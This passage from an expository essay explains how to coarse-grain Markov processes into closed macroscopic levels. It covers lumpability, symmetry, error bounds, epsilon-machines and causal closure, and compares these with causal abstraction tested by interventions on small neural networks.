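1. Start with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}. The chance of moving to 6 is 0 from states 1, 2 and 3 but 0.2 from states 4 and 5, so split the working states into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}.
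2. The row sum into {4, 5} is 0.1 from states 1 and 2 but 0.5 from state 3, so split off {3}.
3. Check the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} and {6}. States 1 and 2 both have row sums of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and states 4 and 5 both have 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Nothing more needs splitting.

The owner can forecast breakdowns from four states as well as from six. No coarser grouping that keeps state 6 apart would pass, because the procedure separates only states that any passing grouping of this kind must separate. The same procedure, started from the four energy levels of the ring of six spins, sorts the 64 microscopic states into eight groups. It splits the level −2 according to whether the smaller block has one, two or three spins.

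Partition refinement on n states and m possible transitions takes time proportional to (m + n) log n, according to *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018). That is fast for a given n, but n grows exponentially with the number of parts in a system. Forty particles with two possible states each would give about a trillion states to sort.

The procedure also needs a complete table of transitions. Inoue (2026), in *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction*, studies a deterministic model of five agents for which the table is incomplete. The agents' influence on one another takes 2,562 different patterns, and Inoue wants to merge patterns while still predicting the next pattern exactly from the merged one and the agents' current actions. Not every pattern occurs with every action, so it may be possible to merge pattern A with B, or B with C, but not A with C.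 B could then be grouped with either, and the grouping is not unique. Inoue treats the task as colouring a graph in which patterns that cannot be merged must have different colours, and proves that the minimum is 692 groups. Inoue had first tried nine families of hand-designed features, such as measures of how much influence each agent has, in all 511 combinations. Some predicted well, but none achieved an exact reduction, which shows that descriptions that seem natural to a researcher can miss merges that the dynamics allow.

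### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

In the gas, we can see that the count will pass without listing any states, because the particles are interchangeable. Rosas's theorem that symmetries produce closed levels extends this observation to any Markov process. A rearrangement g of the microscopic states is a symmetry of the dynamics if it leaves all transition probabilities unchanged:

p(g(y)|g(x)) = p(y|x) for all states x and y.

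A set of such symmetries forms a group if it contains every combination of its members and the reverse of each. The orbit of a state is the set of states that the group's symmetries can turn it into. Merging each orbit into one state gives the closed level.

Let x and x′ belong to the same orbit, so that some symmetry g turns x into x′. For any state y in an orbit B, the probability of moving from x to y equals the probability of moving from x′ to g(y). As y runs through B, g(y) also runs through every state in B exactly once, so the total probability of moving into B is the same from x as from x′.

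In the gas, the symmetries are the ways of relabelling the particles, and each orbit contains all the lists with the same count. Rotating the ring of six spins, reflecting it or flipping every spin leaves the dynamics unchanged. The orbits of these symmetries are the eight groups that refinement produced.

A subgroup (a part of the group that is itself a group) also has orbits, which are smaller than the full group's or the same size. Each subgroup therefore gives a closed level, and Rosas showed that the coarser levels are closed with respect to the finer ones as well as to X. For example, if we allow only the swap of particles 1 and 2 in a three-particle system, the description records how many of those two are on the left and which side particle 3 is on. This description has six states, compared with eight in the full list and four in the count.

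Rosas illustrates the hierarchy with a six-state chain that has the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. In one such chain, the states are the triangle's three corners and the midpoints of its three sides. From a corner, a walker moves to each neighbouring midpoint with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays. From a midpoint, it moves to each neighbouring corner with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays. The triangle has six symmetries: three reflections, two rotations, and leaving everything in place.

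| Symmetries used | Merged states | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from leaving everything in place | Nothing merges | 6 |
| One reflection | The two corners that it swaps; the two midpoints that it swaps | 4 |
| Rotations only | All corners; all midpoints | 2 |
| All six | All corners; all midpoints | 2 |

Each of the three reflections gives a different four-state level. In the two-state level, the walker leaves the corners with probability 0.6 and returns to them with probability 0.2. The rotations alone merge the same states as the full group, so the six subgroups give only five different levels.

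This approach scales to systems that are too large for refinement, because one can often identify the symmetries from the rules. In matching models, items wait until a compatible item arrives, and a graph shows which types are compatible. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) uses the symmetries of that small graph to find lumpable groupings of the much larger set of states. Rosas and colleagues describe a simulation of refugees moving between locations, in which the people are interchangeable under certain conditions. One can then simulate only the number of people at each location, so the computing time depends mainly on the number of locations rather than people. Rosas also applies the theorem to the Hopfield network, a model of memory.

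A level can be closed even when no symmetry swaps the states it merges. In the six-state machine, states 1 and 2 merge, but no symmetry swaps them because the machine stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.7. A search based on symmetry alone would miss this level.

### Levels that are nearly closed

Row sums are rarely exactly equal outside designed models, and probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly. The economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando addressed this problem in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961) by considering nearly decomposable systems, which consist of groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Each group first settles into an internal balance, almost as if it were alone. The groups influence one another over a much longer time, but by then the proportions inside each group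 hardly change, so the group totals are enough to predict one another.

In a four-state chain, states 1 and 2 form one group, and states 3 and 4 form another. The chain crosses to the other group with probability 0.002 from state 1 and never crosses from state 2. When it doesn't cross, it moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. The second group works the same way, and a chain that crosses is equally likely to arrive in either state. The row sums into the other group don't match, but within each group the chain splits its time equally between the two states, so a merged chain that crosses with probability 0.001 should approximate the movement between groups well.

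We can measure how well the merged chain forecasts Z using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. If one forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and the other 40%, and the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the distance is 0.1. Let e be the largest distance, over all microscopic states, between the true probabilities for the next value of Z and the merged chain's. In the small case, e is 0.001.

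Let d_t be the distance between the true distribution of Z_t and the merged chain's forecast for it, with d_0 = 0. Imagine applying the merged transition probabilities to the *true* distribution of Z_t. The result is within e of the truth at t + 1, because it is wrong by at most e for each microscopic state, and averaging over states can't make that worse. The actual forecast applies the same transition probabilities to the *forecast* for Z_t. Applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions never moves them further apart, so this adds at most d_t. Hence

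d_{t+1} ≤ d_t + e, and after T steps d_T ≤ Te.

If the error is at most 0.01 per step, a forecast ten steps ahead is wrong by at most 0.1. The same argument works when the transition probabilities change from step to step, as in a network whose layers differ, provided that e is the largest error at any layer.

Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, derive a similar bound for the harder task of recovering the probability of every microscopic state from the merged chain. Their bound adds any error in the starting distribution to the errors made at each step. A sharper version weights the error from each group by the merged chain's probability of being there, so a badly merged group adds little to the bound if the merged chain is rarely in it.

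We can also bound the error over whole paths instead of at one time. For paths of T steps, Bian and Abate (2017) prove a bound of 1 − (1 − e)^T in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, where e limits how far two states can differ at each step. The same reasoning applies to a merged chain. If the two processes have agreed so far, we can arrange for them to agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − e, so they agree throughout with probability at least (1 − e)^T. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the path bound is 0.63, while Te is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

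Neither formula can be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a system leaves a group with probability e at every step and never returns, but the merged description sets that probability to zero. The forecast after T steps is then wrong by exactly 1 − (1 − e)^T, which is close to Te when Te is small. The errors add up because they all go in the same direction and nothing undoes them. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) likewise uses nearly decomposable chains to show that a general error bound can't be tightened.

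In many systems the bound is much larger than the actual error. If the small case starts in state 1, the chance of crossing at the first step is 0.002, while the merged chain gives 0.001. After that step, the states within each group are equally likely and the merged probabilities are exact, so the error never exceeds 0.001, but the bound after 1,000 steps is 1. The error doesn't accumulate in variant 1 of the three-state chain either, even though e is 0.2. If that chain starts in a, the errors at the first three steps are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, while the bound rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

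The total error need not keep growing, even if each step adds new error. In the merged chain of variant 3, the difference between two forecasts shrinks to 0.7 times its size at every step, because the effect of the starting state fades. If a similar system had a one-step error of e relative to this merged chain, we could replace the inequality above with d_{t+1} ≤ 0.7d_t + e. The error would then stay below e/0.3, about 3.3e, however far ahead we forecast. The bound te is therefore mainly useful for short horizons and for systems in which early differences persist.

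The closure gap is an average, so it can be small even when e, which depends on the worst state, is large. If rare states matter, for example because they precede failures, one should report e or the worst row sums along with the gap.

To search for nearly closed levels, one can run refinement but split a group only when row sums differ by more than a set tolerance. But two states that are each close to a third may not be close to each other. If states have row sums of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and so on up to 0.90, each is close to the next, and merging neighbours would put all of them in one group. Bian and Abate show that a looser definition of approximate equivalence permits this kind of chaining, and that forecasts can then be completely wrong after two steps, however small the tolerance. The tolerance should therefore apply to all pairs in a group, or to the distance between each state and the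 merged chain, as e does. Rosas and colleagues also cite search methods based on eigenvectors and on the entropy form of lumpability, some with extra steps to avoid returning trivial levels such as pure noise.

*Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) uses "approximate lumping" for any grouping that has no exact merged chain, even if the error is large. In some models, one can show that the error is small. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) studies a random walk over possible evolutionary trees and merges trees according to whether they contain a given clade, a set of species that make up one complete branch. The error tends to zero as the number of species in the tree grows, particularly for small clades.

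## Building causal states to compare the two levels

The row-sum test uses only present states, so it rejects levels that can be predicted from their own history but not from their present state alone, such as the cycle that produces AABBAABB. A test that covers those levels has to compare whole pasts. Two pasts of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

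A fair coin has one causal state, because no sequence of past tosses changes the forecast. A process that alternates between 0 and 1 has two, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. In a Markov chain, the forecast depends only on the present state, so two states belong to the same causal state when their rows in the transition matrix are identical.

### An epsilon-machine for a small process

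Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) use the even process as an example in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*. It is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (including zero), 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. We can find the causal states in four steps.

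1. List pasts with their forecasts.

| End of the past | Probability that 1 comes next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1 |
| 011 | 1/2 |
| 0111 | 1 |
| 01111 | 1/2 |

2. Group the pasts that give the same forecast for the next symbol. This produces two groups, "even" and "odd", named after the number of 1s since the last 0.
3. Check longer futures. Add the same symbol to every past in a group and see whether the results all land in one group. Here they do, so pasts that agree about the next symbol also agree about the one after it, and so on. If the results landed in different groups, we would have to split the group and check again, as in partition refinement.
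4. Write down the transitions.

| Causal state | Next symbol | Probability | Next causal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 1/2 | even |
| even | 1 | 1/2 | odd |
| odd | 1 | 1 | even |

The causal states and their transitions make up the epsilon-machine. This machine spends two thirds of its time in the even state, so the entropy of its causal state is 0.918 bits. This entropy is called the statistical complexity, and it measures how much memory optimal prediction requires. No fixed number of past symbols could replace the machine. For example, if the last 20 symbols are all 1s, you can't tell from them whether the run began an even or an odd number of steps ago.

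The study of such machines is called computational mechanics. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes it as an inverse approach because it starts from an observed sequence and looks for the smallest mechanism that could have produced it, whereas statistical mechanics derives large-scale behaviour from microscopic dynamics.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the present causal state and the next symbol always determine the next causal state. To see why, take two pasts in the same causal state and add the symbol s to both. If some future F were more likely after one than after the other, then "s followed by F" would have had different probabilities before we added s, and the two pasts would not have shared a causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that the causal states form a Markov chain, even if the original process isn't one.

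Causal states are also the coarsest grouping of pasts that predicts as well as the full past. If a group contains pasts with different forecasts, anyone who knows only the group has to average those forecasts, which loses information. Every grouping that predicts equally well must therefore be a subdivision of the causal states, apart from pasts that have probability zero.

### The upsilon-machine and causal closure

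A macroscopic process Z has its own epsilon-machine, whose causal states group the pasts of Z. Rosas and colleagues define a second machine for Z, the upsilon-machine, whose states group the pasts of the microscopic process X instead. Two microscopic pasts share a state of the upsilon-machine if they give the same probabilities for every future of Z, even when their forecasts differ on other microscopic details.

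Let E′ be the current causal state of Z, which is the least information from the macroscopic past needed to predict Z as well as that past allows. Let U be the current state of the upsilon-machine, which is the least information from the microscopic past needed to predict Z as well as possible.

Z is causally closed when the two machines coincide, meaning that U and E′ determine each other. For the particle count in the box of gas, U and E′ are both the present count, so the count is causally closed.

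An upsilon-machine and an epsilon-machine can have the same number of states and still differ. In variant 1 of the three-state chain, the probability of moving to c is 0.1 from a and 0.5 from both b and c, so the upsilon-machine has the states {a} and {b, c}. The epsilon-machine of Z also has two states, {a, b} and {c}. When Z is 0, the chain could be in a or b, so the upsilon-machine could be in either of its states.

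Theorem 1 of Rosas and colleagues states that causal and informational closure are equivalent. The proof starts by writing the closure gap as a difference:

gap = I(X⁻; Z⁺) − I(Z⁻; Z⁺).

U gives the same forecast of Z⁺ as the whole microscopic past, and E′ gives the same forecast as the whole past of Z. We can therefore replace the pasts with the machines' states without changing either term:

gap = I(U; Z⁺) − I(E′; Z⁺).

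If Z is causally closed, U and E′ determine each other, so they carry the same information about Z⁺ and the gap is zero.

For the other direction, suppose the gap is zero however far ahead we predict, so E′ predicts Z as well as U does. E′ is a function of the past of Z, which is a function of the past of X, so E′ also sorts microscopic pasts into groups. All the pasts in a group must give the same forecast for Z, because averaging different forecasts would make E′ predict Z less well than U. They therefore belong to the same state of the upsilon-machine, so E′ determines U.

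So U is also a function of the past of Z. E′ is the coarsest function of that past that predicts Z as well as the whole past does. U predicts Z equally well, so it must be at least as fine as E′, and therefore U determines E′. U and E′ therefore determine each other, so Z is causally closed.

A shorter argument starts from the zero gap, which means that the microscopic and macroscopic forecasts agree for essentially every history. Two microscopic pasts therefore give the same forecast for Z exactly when the corresponding pasts of Z do, so the two machines group histories in the same way.

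### What "causal" means here

Both machines depend only on conditional probabilities, which one can estimate by observing a system without intervening in it. Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that causality enters their theory "only in an extremely weak sense". They start from Hume's idea that one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and replace "always" with a fixed probability.

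This can go wrong if X leaves something out. Suppose X records a barometer reading and the weather, but not the air pressure. A falling reading helps predict a storm, so the upsilon-machine for the weather distinguishes high readings from low ones. But moving the needle by hand won't cause a storm. If X also included the air pressure, the reading would add nothing to the forecast, and the upsilon-machine wouldn't use it to distinguish states.

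Causal closure therefore supports claims about interventions only if X describes the system fully. Rosas and colleagues state an equivalent condition, that the conditional probabilities stay correct when someone intervenes. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats epsilon-machines as a special case of causal abstraction, a framework that compares two levels by intervening on both.

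Even with a complete X, causal closure doesn't always mean that one can control Z by setting its present value. In the cycle a, b, c, d, where Z is A for the first two states and B for the last two, Z is causally closed because its last two letters reveal the exact position. But if someone forces Z to be A by putting the system into a or b at random, the next letter could be either A or B, and the letters from before the intervention no longer help predict it. Controlling the next letter requires setting the causal state of Z, which here means choosing between a and b. The particle count doesn't have this problem because its present value is its causal state.

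### Computational closure

You can use an epsilon-machine to generate a sequence by picking transitions at random and writing down their symbols. You can also feed in a recorded sequence, and each symbol then determines the next causal state. Computational closure concerns this second use.

Suppose a machine accepts the inputs a, b and c, and its states fall into several clusters. The inputs a and b move it around within a cluster, while c moves it to the next cluster. An observer who can't tell a from b can't follow the exact state, but can still follow the cluster. If we merge a with b and treat each cluster as a single state, we get a smaller machine in which the current state and the input still determine the next state.

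For epsilon-machines, let E be the current causal state of X. Z is computationally closed if some function f* turns E into E′, or in other words, if merging causal states of X gives the causal states of Z. The following diagram shows the condition:

```
X  --- find causal states --->  E
|                               |
f                               f*
|                               |
v                               v
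Z  --- find causal states --->  E′
```

Two routes lead from X to E′. You can coarse-grain X into Z and find the causal states of Z, or you can find the causal states of X and merge some of them. The diagram commutes if both routes give the same result. In that case, someone who already has the epsilon-machine of X can simplify it to get the epsilon-machine of Z, without going back to the data.

Theorem 2 states that causal closure implies computational closure if Z_t depends only on the present state X_t. A forecast for X also gives a forecast for Z, because the probability of a future of Z is the sum of the probabilities of all the futures of X that would produce it. Two pasts that give the same forecast for X therefore give the same forecast for Z, so E determines U. If Z is causally closed, U determines E′, so E determines E′.

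We can now put the three-state chain through the machines.

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal states of X | {a}, {b, c} | {a}, {b}, {c} | {a, b}, {c} |
| States of the upsilon-machine | {a}, {b, c} | {a}, {b}, {c} | {a, b}, {c} |
| Causal states of Z | {a, b}, {c} | {a, b}, {c} | {a, b}, {c} |
| Computationally closed | no | yes | yes |
| Causally and informationally closed | no | no | yes |

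In variant 1, b and c have identical rows and so share a causal state of X, but Z separates them. Merging causal states of X can't separate b from c again, so Z isn't computationally closed. In variant 2, all three rows differ, and merging a with b gives the causal states of Z, so Z is computationally closed. It isn't informationally closed, because a and b still give different forecasts. Variant 3 passes every test.

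### Levels that look simpler or more complicated than they are

A level can be computationally closed even if its own past gives none of the available information about its future. One example is the four-state chain X that records the current coin toss and the next one, where Z shows only the current toss. Only the next toss matters for the future of X, so X has two causal states, "heads next" and "tails next", and so does the upsilon-machine. Z looks like a fair coin, so its epsilon-machine has one state. Merging the two causal states of X produces that one state, so Z is computationally closed despite its gap of one bit. Every level that looks like independent random draws is computationally closed for the same reason, since its single state can always be obtained by merging all the causal states of the level below.

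Merging states can also make the epsilon-machine larger. Rosas and colleagues describe a type of three-state chain where this happens, and the numbers below give an example.

| Current state | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | .5 | .3 | .2 |
| b | .5 | .3 | .2 |
| c | .1 | 0 | .9 |

X has two causal states, {a, b} and {c}. Let Z be A when X is a, and B when X is b or c. The chain never moves from c to b, so the longer Z stays at B, the more likely it is that X is c, and the less likely Z is to return to A. The chance of returning is 0.34 after one B, 0.21 after two, 0.14 after three and 0.11 after four, and it keeps falling towards 0.1 without reaching it. Each number of consecutive Bs therefore gives a different forecast and has its own causal state, so Z has infinitely many. Merging X's two causal states can't produce infinitely many, so Z isn't computationally closed.

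Theorem 2 also doesn't extend to coarse-grainings that use earlier states of X. Let X be a series of fair coin tosses, and let Z consist of the last two tosses. The past of Z contains all the tosses in the past of X, so the gap is zero and Z is informationally closed. But Z isn't computationally closed, because it has two causal states, one for each result of the latest toss, which will be part of Z's next value, while X has only one. Rosas and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a delayed copy, Z_t = X_{t−1}, which they describe as informationally closed. However, a delayed copy of a random chain has a positive gap, because the microscopic past includes X_t, which is the next value of Z.

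### Lumping causal states

Theorem 3 connects closure to lumpability of the causal states of X, rather than of the states of X itself. The causal states always form a Markov chain, so the theory of lumpable Markov chains applies even when X isn't a Markov chain.

If Z is computationally closed, the causal states of X are weakly lumpable, since merging them gives the causal states of Z, which also form a Markov chain. Conversely, any weakly lumpable grouping of the causal states defines a computationally closed level. Strong lumpability corresponds to informational closure in the same way, if Z depends only on the present state of X. This part of the theorem assumes that the chain of causal states can reach every state from every other and has no fixed period.

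Variant 1 shows why it matters which states one lumps. X itself is weakly lumpable there, but Z isn't computationally closed, because b and c already share a causal state. In the cycle that produces AABBAABB, X and Z both have four causal states, and these match one to one. There is nothing to merge, so the row sums of the causal states match automatically, even though those of a and b do not. (The cycle has a fixed period, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the level is closed all the same.)

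Rosas and colleagues conclude that informational closure is the more robust property, because strong lumpability, unlike weak lumpability, doesn't depend on how the chain starts. If the four-state chain starts in the state that records heads now and heads next, the next toss is certain, so the one-state machine for Z gives the wrong forecast. Theorem 3 also lets us search for closed levels by estimating the causal states of X and then running partition refinement or another lumping method on them.

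### The lattice of closed levels

We can order levels of description by detail, placing one above another if it merges some of the other's states. X is at the bottom, and the constant description, which merges everything, is at the top. This order is a lattice, so any two levels have a least detailed level that determines both and a most detailed level that each of them determines.

Several closed levels can lie between the bottom and the top. Rosas and colleagues consider a random walker on a network made of modules, with strong links inside each module and weak links between them. If there are two modules of 10 nodes and three of 20, the walker's position has 80 possible values, its module has five, and the size of its module has two. Both the module and its size are closed, because from every node in modules of the same size, the walker has the same chance of staying in its module and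 the same chance of moving to any particular module outside it.

A list of closed levels can make a system seem to have more structure than it does. If part of X is pure noise, the noise is a closed level. If X contains the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and that temperature is closed, the list includes it twice. Rosas and colleagues therefore order the epsilon-machines of the closed levels instead of the levels themselves. Noise and the constant description each have a single causal state, so they share the place at the top. The two temperature readings have causal states that determine each other, so they share a single place of their own. Levels with equivalent machines are called "computationally equivalent". Two separate rooms with identical heating systems aren't equivalent in this sense, because the state of one doesn't determine the state of the other.

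A closed level may or may not be trivial, and it may or may not have the same machine as X. The three-state chain can produce all four combinations. The level in each row below is closed because the probability of moving to c is 0.1 from both a and b.

| Row for a | Row for b | Row for c | Causal states of X | Causal states of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .60 .30 .10 | .45 .45 .10 | .10 .10 .80 | 3 | 2 |
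| .45 .45 .10 | .45 .45 .10 | .10 .10 .80 | 2 | 2 |
| .60 .30 .10 | .45 .45 .10 | .45 .45 .10 | 2 | 1 |
| .45 .45 .10 | .45 .45 .10 | .45 .45 .10 | 1 | 1 |

The particle count in the gas is like the first row, since the count's own machine is simpler than the machine for the full list. The second row is variant 3, where Z leaves out only a distinction that doesn't affect the future of X.

The Hopfield network is a larger example of the second kind. Its neurons are either on (+1) or off (−1), and its connections store a set of patterns. Rosas and colleagues take Z to be the list of overlaps, which measure how closely the current activity matches each pattern. The connection between two neurons is the sum, over all patterns, of the product of their values in the pattern, divided by the number of neurons. Adding up the inputs to neuron j therefore gives

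input to neuron j = Σ (value of neuron j in the pattern) × (overlap with the pattern),

summing over all patterns. The input determines the probability that the neuron will be on at the next step, so the overlaps are enough to forecast every neuron as well as the overlaps themselves. X and Z are computationally equivalent, even though many different patterns of activity have the same overlaps.

Rosas tested coarser levels in simulated Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Some levels ignored rotation, and one recorded only which letter the activity resembled. At these levels, the current state predicted the state 250 steps later much better than it did for random groupings with the same number of states. But random groupings are an easy comparison, and the proof from symmetry is stronger evidence for closure.

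### Two conserved parities

A quantity that never changes is always informationally closed, but it can be trivial or non-trivial. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Take five cells in a ring, each containing 0 or 1. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Under rule 60, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its neighbour on one particular side, and 0 otherwise. Let Z be the parity of the ring, meaning whether its number of 1s is odd or even.

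Under rule 150, each cell contributes to three new values, so the parity of the total doesn't change. For example, 10000 becomes 11001. Under rule 60, each cell contributes to two new values, so the new total is always even. If each cell is combined with its right neighbour, for example, 10000 becomes 10001.

If all 32 states are equally likely at the start, the parity under rule 150 has two causal states, with no transitions between them. The parity preserves one of the five bits that the ring preserves. Under rule 60, the parity is even from the first step onwards, so it has only one causal state. Intervening to flip one cell changes the parity permanently under rule 150, but under rule 60 the parity is even again one step later.

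Z carries 1 bit of information about its own future under rule 150 and none under rule 60, so this measure also distinguishes the two cases. In general, a process has a single causal state exactly when its past carries no information about its future, so one can find trivial levels without the machines. The machines are more useful for finding duplicates and for comparing what different levels compute.

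### Combining two closed levels

Tracking two closed levels together does not always give a closed level, although Rosas and colleagues imply that it does when they describe the closed levels as a sublattice of all the coarse-grainings. Suppose a system consists of three bits, u, v and h. At each step, u and h take new random values. The new v equals the new u if the old h was 0, and the opposite of the new u if the old h was 1.

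Taken separately, u and v are each a fresh coin toss at every step, so both are closed. But whether the next u and v will match depends on the present h, which can't be inferred from the history of u and v. The description that tracks both therefore has a gap of 1 bit, so anyone who plans to use several descriptions together has to test them jointly.

If two levels pass the row-sum test, combining them in the other direction gives a level that also passes. We merge two states whenever either level merges them, and continue until no further mergers follow. Each group in the result is a union of groups from the first level, and also a union of groups from the second. Two states merged by either level therefore have equal row sums into every new group, and so do states joined through a chain of such mergers.

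### Estimating the machines from data

Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying the theory to real systems is estimating large epsilon-machines. Ten on-off variables have 2^50 (about a quadrillion) possible histories over five steps, and almost none of them will occur twice in a record. An analyst has to guess which histories give the same forecast without seeing most of them often enough to measure what follows them.

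Telling causal states apart can take a lot of data, even in small systems. In the example with infinitely many causal states, the chance of returning to A is 0.105 after five Bs and 0.102 after six. The difference exceeds two standard errors only with about 70,000 observations of each case. With less data, an analyst would probably merge the two states, which would barely affect the forecasts but would give the machine the wrong number of states.

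Computational closure is especially sensitive to such errors because it depends on whether probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose we change the row for b in variant 1 from .25, .25, .50 to .251, .251, .498. The states b and c no longer share a causal state, so Z becomes computationally closed, even though the closure gap barely changes. With real data, it therefore makes sense to estimate the gap first, and to treat a finding about computational closure with caution unless it holds under small changes in the estimated probabilities.

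### Closure and novelty

McKenzie is right to question how closure relates to novelty (having properties that the parts lack), because neither implies the other. In the box of gas, the side that particle 1 is on is a closed description, because the particle's chance of crossing doesn't depend on the other particles. It isn't novel, though, since it is a property of a single part. Which side holds more particles is a property of the whole gas that no single particle has, but it isn't closed.

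McKenzie nevertheless calls a level of reality well defined if it is closed. On this view, closure is about whether a level can have its own laws, while novelty is about whether its properties differ in kind from those of the parts. A theory of emergence could require both, but the theorems about causal states concern only closure.

Liu and Zhang (2026) raise a related problem in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*. Merging every state into one satisfies any requirement that the two levels be consistent, so consistency can't show that the higher level is better in any way. The epsilon-machine shows that this one-state level is trivial, but it doesn't rank the other levels. Liu and Zhang propose calling a level emergent only if it is consistent with the lower level and improves on it in some chosen attribute, so a level can be emergent for one attribute but not another.

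## Testing closure by intervention

An experimenter can put a system into states that it never enters on its own, so a level of description can pass every test on observed data and still fail when someone intervenes. The earlier three-state chain, where Z is 0 for a and b and 1 for c, can illustrate this if we change its rows so that no state leads to b.

| Current state | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
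| a | .9 | 0 | .1 |
| b | .5 | 0 | .5 |
| c | .2 | 0 | .8 |

If the chain starts in a or c, it never visits b. Z = 0 then always corresponds to state a, so the closure gap is exactly zero for a record of any length. Z moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.2.

Someone can set Z to 0 by putting the chain in either a or b. From b, the probability of moving to c is 0.5. If they choose between a and b at random, the average probability is 0.3, three times the forecast, and knowing which state they chose gives 0.147 bits of information about whether the chain moves to c.

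This level is weakly lumpable but not strongly lumpable. Z is a Markov chain with fixed probabilities if X starts in a or c, but not if X starts in b. The row-sum test can show this only if it includes the row for b, which no record of ordinary operation contains.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares two levels under intervention by describing each with a causal model. The model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value, as when someone tapes down a light switch.

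The comparison needs two maps. One, τ, translates low-level values into high-level values, like a coarse-graining. The other, ω, translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. For a low-level model L and a high-level model H, the requirement is

τ(outcome of L under i) = outcome of H under ω(i)

for every low-level intervention i that ω covers. Intervening and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining the intervention and then running the high-level model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, credit this condition, called exact transformation, to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017).

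Exact transformation is very general. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact transformation does not specify where in the low-level model each high-level variable is represented. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction (2019) does, by assigning each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables. These sets do not overlap, and some low-level variables may be left out. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many published definitions are special cases of a single one.

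Here is an example adapted from Geiger and colleagues. The high-level model takes four bits. B₁ is 1 if the first two bits match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the output C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. The low-level model is a small neural network. Two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both 0 if the first two bits match. Two more units do the same for the last two bits. If s is the sum of the first two units and t the sum of the other two, the network's output is

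y = max(0, |s − t| − 0.99(s + t)).

The map τ sets B₁ to 1 if the first two units are equal, B₂ to 1 if the other two are equal, and C to 1 if y is 0.

An interchange intervention replaces part of one run with the values from another. Let the base input be 0, 0, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so s = 0, t = 1, y = 0.01 and C = 0. Let the source input be 1, 0, 0, 0, whose first pair doesn't match. Copying the first two units from the source run into the base run makes s = 1, so y falls to 0 and C becomes 1. The high-level model also gives C = 1, because changing B₁ to 0 makes it equal to B₂, which is already 0.

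Interchange interventions use only values that some input produces. If you instead set both of the first two units to 1, which no input does, τ still gives B₁ = 1. If the last two bits match, the high-level model then predicts C = 1, but the network outputs y = 0.02, so C = 0. Geiger and colleagues' definition of constructive abstraction allows τ to be undefined for such values, so this failure doesn't count against the abstraction.

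Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the high-level model's output after the corresponding swap. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, so researchers first apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activations and swap coordinates of the result. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a version of this matching task, no set of individual units worked, but rotating the activation space was enough. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the alignment map to make the network's outputs after swaps agree with the high-level model's.

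### What causal closure and causal abstraction guarantee

We can compare causal abstraction with causal closure by treating one step of a Markov chain as two causal models, one in which X_t determines the probabilities for X_{t+1} and one in which Z_t determines the probabilities for Z_{t+1}. If we set X_t to a state and then coarse-grain the result, we get that state's row sums, which are its total probabilities of moving into each group. If we coarse-grain the intervention first, we set Z_t to the state's group and get the merged chain's probabilities. The two results agree for every state exactly when states in the same group have the same row sums, which is strong lumpability.

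A level that passes this test is therefore also causally closed, but a causally closed level can fail it in two ways:

- Histories that never occur have no effect on the epsilon-machine or the upsilon-machine. The chain with the unvisited state b is causally closed in ordinary operation, although intervening on it gives the wrong result.
- The present value of Z may not be its causal state. The cycle that produces AABBAABB passes only if the high-level variable is the causal state instead of the present letter.

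Causal closure covers predictions any distance into the future and requires no hypothesis about the high-level mechanism, because one builds the machines from the data. Causal abstraction requires a proposed high-level model, but it can test claims about which high-level variables affect which others, and it can include states that ordinary operation never reaches. Its guarantee applies only to the interventions that were compared.

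### A benchmark with known answers

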